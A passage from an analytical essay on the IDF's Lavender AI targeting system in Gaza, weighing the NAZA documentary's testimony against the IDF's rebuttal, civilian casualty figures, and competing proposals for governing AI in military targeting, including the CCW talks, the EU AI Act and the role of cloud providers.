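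There is some evidence that officers rejected proposed targets. Israeli defence sources told Ynetnews, in *Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, that officers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality concerns or the possible presence of hostages. But these reasons concern the risk to other people, not whether the software had picked the wrong man. "Hundreds" is also hard to interpret without the total number of proposed targets.

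### NAZA and the IDF's rebuttal

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities.

One witness in the film *Naza* says 20 expected civilian deaths "became a benchmark" in the hunt for suspected Hamas operatives, according to The National's *Naza review Israeli testimonies expose machinery of killing in Gaza* (2026). He also recalls an approval for an attack expected to kill 500 civilians. The film is only partly independent confirmation of the earlier reporting, because its directors had already published some of the testimonies in +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian.

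The day after the premiere, the IDF said nobody could verify that the witnesses had even served in the military. On 1 October it issued a longer rebuttal. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes its seven points, which amount to the following:

1. Binding directives distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibit intentional attacks on civilians.
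2. The IDF never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill 500 civilians, or anything close to that.
3. AI has never independently selected targets.
4. Directives never gave automatic permission to put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.
5. Lavender helps analysts and is not a database of approved targets.
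6. Directives do not allow officers to treat an evacuation warning as permission to ignore civilians who stay behind.
7. The IDF assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

The points about distinction, fixed numbers and evacuation warnings describe the directives, which soldiers can break. The seventh point is about practice, but the IDF says it flew tens of thousands of targeting missions, so hundreds of reviews are compatible with the claim that the military stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets.

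The denial about 500 deaths is much stronger because it is specific and a single authentic document could disprove it. The IDF complains in i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) that the film gives no targets, dates or places for the strikes it describes. Unless more evidence appears, one man's anonymous recollection is not enough to establish that such an approval was given.

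The IDF has also denied ever authorising an attack that it expected to endanger more than 100 people when the only target was a single Hamas commander. This contradicts what Abraham's sources said about the strikes on a battalion commander and on Ayman Nofal, unless those strikes also had other targets, as the IDF says some attacks on senior figures did.

### Permission or threshold?

The military official who spoke to i24NEWS thinks the witness mistook an authorisation threshold for permission to kill a certain number of civilians. With a threshold of 20, an officer of a certain rank may decide on strikes with up to 20 expected deaths and must refer anything above that to a superior. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, an opinion piece defending the IDF, points out that a strike below the threshold can be disproportionate and one above it can be lawful.

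This is a real legal distinction, but it disappears if officers approve every strike under the threshold. The New York Times reported that after 7 October the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. It also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger per day, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn. The IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed but denied giving officers sweeping authority. RUSI thinks the number of strikes makes fixed limits more likely than careful assessments of each one.

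Airwars, which monitors conflicts, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Strikes on that scale were therefore not rare, though the deaths do not show what commanders had expected.

### What the witnesses could know

The IDF's main objection to *NAZA* is that its witnesses saw only the early intelligence stage. An analyst might remember an estimate of 50 deaths without knowing that planners later changed the weapon or that a commander cancelled the strike. Shapiro (2026) reports in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the IDF also complains that the film leaves out the planners, legal advisers and commanders, and that the filmmakers did not put their allegations to the military first. Those omissions weaken the film as evidence of what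 happened at the later stages. But the IDF had not obtained a copy of the film when it wrote its rebuttal, and relied partly on a representative who had attended a screening.

The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some witnesses took part in several stages, including final approval. It says it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. Zlochin answers that the newspaper's coverage had presented the witnesses mainly as intelligence officers, but a few of them could still have approved strikes. The Guardian's checks make it less likely that the witnesses invented their stories, although the newspaper has a stake in the film and outsiders can't check the accounts against documents they haven't seen.

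Even if the IDF is right about every witness, its objection does not undermine the central claim about Lavender. The IDF itself says that identifying targets is the analyst's job, and officers from the intelligence stage would know whether analysts examined the evidence or approved names without checking. Their testimony is weaker on how many civilians commanders finally agreed to put at risk.

### The classified database

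In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported figures from a classified database whose existence the IDF confirmed. As of May 2025, the database listed 47,653 people as active members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and recorded about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead. The Gaza Health Ministry's death toll was then 53,000. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 percent of the dead.

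The Algemeiner's *ITV's 'Breaking Ranks'* objects that this subtracts a count of confirmed militants from a Hamas-run total. The investigation's own sources agreed that the database misses some fighters, such as those the army could not identify by name. The ministry's total is probably too low as well. The IDF did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

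A much higher militant count would lower the civilian percentage a lot, but most of the dead would still be civilians. Halevi, the outgoing chief of staff, said in January 2025 that Israel had killed 20,000 militants. By that count, about 62 percent of the 53,000 dead would be civilians. Neither figure shows how many died because of AI recommendations, since the total includes deaths from every kind of attack.

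The database could also help measure Lavender's error rate. Sources said the database's list of names came from the armed groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify. If that is right, the IDF could compare those names with the people Lavender marked in 2023 and get a much better estimate than its hand-checked sample provided. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### Did the software or the policy matter more?

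RUSI blames human choices alone for failures of accuracy and discrimination, even though it thinks the IDF used AI to speed up and expand its targeting. Good evidence supports treating policy as the main cause. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that the army bombed residential areas when it did not know exactly where Hamas commanders were hiding underground. This tactic did not require a recommendation system to supply a precise target.

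People can also misidentify targets without much help from software. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven aid workers in a World Central Kitchen convoy. A Guardian investigation, carried in the Irish Examiner's *‘Guilt by association’*, attributes the strike to a practice of treating people as targets because of whom they were near. The IDF blamed specific mistakes by a handful of officers. The Jerusalem Post reports that in leaked testimony, whose authenticity the IDF has not denied, an officer was asked whether armed men made the whole convoy a target and answered "Certainly".

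The timing of the civilian deaths also suggests that the IDF's rules affected the toll. The Cipher Brief, summarising the New York Times, says that the IDF tightened its rules in November 2023 and that civilian casualty ratios fell. The military still had its software. But other things changed that month, including the ground campaign and the number of people who had fled, so the timing is not conclusive.

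The best reply is that a rule allowing strikes on every member of Hamas's military wing would have had limited effect without a quick way to find thousands of junior members and their homes. B.'s account of lowering Lavender's threshold on days when targets ran short supports this.

The reply works well for the home strikes on junior militants but poorly for much of the other bombing. Even for the home strikes, it is too strong to say that only software could have supplied the names, since the army later got a longer list from captured documents. But in October 2023, software was probably the only way to get so many names so fast.

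Total deaths are the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike. Doubling either one doubles the deaths, so it makes little sense to assign the software and the policy separate percentages of the blame. But policy probably mattered more, because the software mainly increased the number of strikes, while commanders influenced both numbers. They decided that junior members were targets, where to set the threshold for targeting, when to bomb and how many bystander deaths they would accept. Still, the mass bombing of junior militants' homes would have been much harder without Lavender.

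## Competing proposals for governing AI in targeting

Access Now wants governments to ban software like Lavender. Human Rights Watch would keep AI out of targeting until states meet strict conditions, and the IDF thinks the existing law of war and its own procedures are enough.

### Banning target generation

Access Now calls on governments to ban target generation systems, predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance. It also wants to abolish the databases and surveillance infrastructure behind them, because a government that collects the data in peacetime can easily use it in war.

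Access Now does not define "target generation system", and a definition would be hard to write. A program that scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group would clearly fall under the ban. But a program that spots rocket launchers in satellite images also generates targets, and a tool that only sorts an analyst's files could, under a less conspicuous name, do much of what Lavender does. Israel has played down its targeting software by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). A workable ban would probably have to forbid a function, such as rating individuals as candidates for attack, whatever the software is called.

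Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a military can copy a program in minutes and keep it on a classified network. Surveillance is more visible because it needs cameras, checkpoints, data centres and contracts. The surveillance part of Access Now's proposal may therefore be easier to enforce, even though it sounds more extreme.

The main objection to a ban is that it would take away tools that could protect civilians. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises the argument that faster processing and better pattern recognition might reduce human error and help militaries obey the law. It also says that reports from Gaza suggest the opposite. A narrow ban on rating people would answer much of the objection, because it would still allow the rocket-launcher program. The objection is harder to answer for surveillance. The IDF reportedly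 used facial recognition early in the war to look for hostages as well as suspected militants, so Access Now would have to argue that even the search for hostages does not justify cataloguing a population's faces.

### Limits on use

Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) proposed a much narrower rule, that no one should make a targeting decision based solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an officer who listens to a voice and confirms that the target is male has relied on one extra fact and could claim to have complied.

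By June 2026 the group was asking for a lot more. In Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for a UN meeting, it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. States could lift the moratorium once they had ensured that:

- the data are reliable, and nobody gathered them by violating human rights;
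- people have meaningful control, at a speed and scale they can mentally keep up with;
- no life-and-death decision is automated in practice, whatever the formal procedure;
- the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about how they use them.

Human Rights Watch considers Israel's surveillance of Gaza incompatible with human rights law. Lavender would therefore fail the first condition even if officers reviewed every name carefully, so the moratorium amounts to a ban on Lavender. A different system, built on lawfully collected data, could still meet that condition.

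Some checks would happen before a military uses a system. Human Rights Watch admits this is difficult, because engineers struggle to formally verify probabilistic software, simulations give only a partial picture, and data from one war may be a poor test for another. Traceability could help more once a system is in use. If the software logged each recommendation, the evidence the reviewer opened and the length of the review, an investigator could find out whether 20-second reviews were normal. But someone outside the chain of command would need access to the logs. Human Rights Watch asks states to develop common audit practices but does not propose an international inspectorate.

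Militaries will object that careful review is too slow for modern war. The British army has tested Project ASGARD, a system it said cut the time between finding and striking a target from hours or days to minutes. In the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven system, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's pace.

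Human Rights Watch replies that the law requires all feasible precautions, and that a military cannot choose a fast method and then use the resulting lack of time as an excuse. This argument is strong when the target is a junior militant asleep at home, since the army can usually take another day to check who he is. It is weaker when the target is a missile launcher about to fire.

### Relying on existing law

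The IDF's position would add no new prohibitions. The best argument for it is that attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks are already illegal, whether the target's name came from a program, an informer or a captured document. If commanders' policies mattered more than the software, as they probably did in Gaza, enforcing existing law might save more lives than writing new rules about AI.

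Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, also start from existing law but reach a very different conclusion. In their June 2026 paper, *Automating civilian harm*, they argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, they place Lavender early in what experts call the "kill chain". Lavender's results pass through coordination and timing systems to the jets, artillery or ground troops that carry out the strikes.

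Lavender's score reportedly reflects membership of an armed group or closeness to one, and everyone above the threshold becomes a target. The legal test, however, is whether the particular person is a fighter, and a militant's brother can be very close to Hamas while remaining a civilian. Unless the score separates fighters from civilians perfectly, any threshold low enough to produce many targets will also make some civilians targets, and whoever sets it accepts those errors in advance.

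The argument depends on how analysts turned scores into targets. Examining each person independently, as the IDF's rules require, could catch many of the errors before a strike. But if analysts adopted the lists wholesale, as Abraham's sources say, Woodcock and Rehak's conclusion is hard to avoid.

Under the IDF's approach, its own lawyers, commanders and investigators are mostly responsible for compliance, and outsiders see very little. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September. In May, Human Rights Watch also found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake, including material on projecting civilian harm from attacks.

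The main objection is that the military judges its own conduct. A defender could reply that secrecy is necessary, because militants who knew which habits raise a score would change them. That is a good reason to hide the features from the public, but not from an independent inspector with a security clearance, and it doesn't justify withholding totals such as how many recommendations officers rejected.

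Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, and states that have can carry out the reviews in secret.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons miss Lavender

An autonomous weapon both selects and attacks its targets, while Lavender at most selects them. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, accepts that Lavender is a data processing system and not an autonomous weapon, because a person separately decides whether to strike.

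A treaty banning autonomous weapons could therefore have failed to restrict Lavender, even if Israel had signed and obeyed it. Such a treaty might also encourage evasion, because a military could take a system outside the treaty's definition by adding a single human approval, which could last only a few seconds.

One solution is to define human control by what a person can find out and refuse, which is roughly the aim of Human Rights Watch's conditions. The group still wants a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. It thinks treating AI as a single "weapon" misunderstands a technology that militaries spread across many connected systems. This is reasonable, but it requires diplomats to win two arguments, and they have not yet won either.

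### The international talks in late 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one.

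The CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this weakened the text. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by 3:30 the text no longer included "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding.

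Løvold favours a treaty and regards this as a failure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward because states will now begin drafting. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and the critics seem more realistic about what to expect. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the talks will continue until 2028, and Russia and the United States can each veto the result.

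Decision-support systems are discussed in a separate process that is even less advanced. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no country has a veto, but its resolutions do not bind states. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, affirmed that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, which provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and a written factual summary, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

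UN members voted 167 to 5 for the draft of that second resolution, with 5 abstentions. Israel voted against it, along with the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. It now said the resolution risked leading towards a global system of governance, which it called "unwelcome and unhelpful", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Israel's vote is consistent with the IDF's view that existing law is enough, but the vote alone does not show why Israel opposed the resolution.

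States and non-governmental organisations discussed military AI on 15–17 June 2026, in the first such exchanges held under UN auspices (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The exchanges might grow into a permanent forum, but Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that this will be difficult because existing initiatives are fragmented and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

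Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026). The first two produced a "call to action" and a "blueprint for action". These texts cover a wider range of military AI than the CCW talks, so they can address decision support. But Human Rights Watch complains that their abstract language about "responsibility" may obscure states' existing duties under international law.

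### Civilian AI laws and their military exemptions

Access Now wants the same technologies banned in peace and in war. The EU's AI Act imposes a small part of that ban in peacetime. Article 5 prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" leaves a gap similar to the one in Human Rights Watch's 2024 rule.

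Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use something like Lavender without violating the Act, even though a police force could violate it with a crude crime-prediction program. The law of war would still apply to the army.

Israel is outside the EU, but it has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. However, Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention's scope. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. Intelligence agencies might therefore face slightly more pressure than armies, though the convention does not bind Israel unless Israel ratifies it.

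### The technology companies

Access Now accuses Google, Amazon and Meta of risking complicity in Israel's alleged crimes. Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and machine learning to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. The accusation against Meta is weaker because it rests on a suggestion that Lavender uses WhatsApp metadata, such as group membership. Even if it does, Israel could have taken the data from intercepted traffic or seized phones without Meta's help, and WhatsApp has said that it does not give governments information in bulk.

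In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen steeply after 7 October. It also reported that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate surveillance material, which analysts could compare with the output of its own targeting systems. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

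In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. In September, after another review, it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the August report, and it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

The most recent accusations concern Amazon. Citing leaked documents and military sources, the Guardian reported in November 2026 that the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the war to use Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service. The IDF declined to discuss its contracts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Amazon's cloud division said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers.

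Under the UN's non-binding principles on business and human rights, companies should investigate the risks linked to their business relationships. Human Rights Watch argues that they should investigate more thoroughly during a war. Microsoft said it had relied on business records for its own review and had not opened the customer's files, so a supplier can learn something about how a military uses its services without reading the military's data.

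If only one company cuts a customer off, the customer may just move its data to a competitor. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said that it planned to transfer them to Amazon. If all the big providers refused together, the effect would be greater, because few companies can store and process so much material. Israel seems to take that risk seriously. The Jerusalem Post reported that the country's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 against relying on foreign AI companies and argued for independent data centres.

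A joint refusal could therefore slow Israel down and cost it money until it built a replacement. The refusal would probably hamper the processing of calls and photographs more than it would hamper Lavender, since this reporting does not show that Lavender ran on a commercial cloud.
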